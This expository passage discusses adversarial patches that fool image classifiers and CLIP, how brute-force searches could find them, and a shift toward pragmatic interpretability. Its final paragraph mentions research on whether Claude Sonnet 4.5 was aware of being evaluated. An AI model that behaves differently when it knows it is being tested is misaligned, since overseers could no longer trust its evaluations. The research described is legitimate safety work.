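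The baseball beside the whale is probably the defenders' strongest example, because the combination is so unlikely to appear in a test set. But outside testing could also find it. Baseballs, steam locomotives and carbonara are all ImageNet classes. A tester could take one picture of each of the 1,000 classes and paste it into 50 photographs of every class, making 50 million pictures. One modern graphics processor could probably classify them in less than a day. Each classification gives a score for every class, so the results would cover all possible wrong answers. A single picture of a baseball might not work, but using ten would still be feasible.

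This search would have taken more computing time in 2019, and apparently nobody had thought of it. The atlas needed only one pass over a million photographs, plus generating the pictures on the map. The atlas also showed why the baseball patch worked, whereas the search would return a very long list of successful patches to sort through. The brute-force search for words that fool CLIP had a similar trade-off, since it found most of them but missed the dollar signs.

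Neither inspecting a model's features nor testing it from outside can show which of its cues are flaws. According to *Peel, Don't Whack*, the training data alone can't settle this in general, because two different accounts of how the data arose can fit the data equally well but imply that different cues will remain reliable. Someone has to know, for example, that factories stamp their names on pictures of boxes and that a box without the stamp is still a box.

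Some researchers who work mainly on language models have also moved towards practical tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes his team's shift to tasks whose results it can check on current models. One case study that influenced him was the Anthropic interpretability team's work on whether the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was aware of being evaluated.
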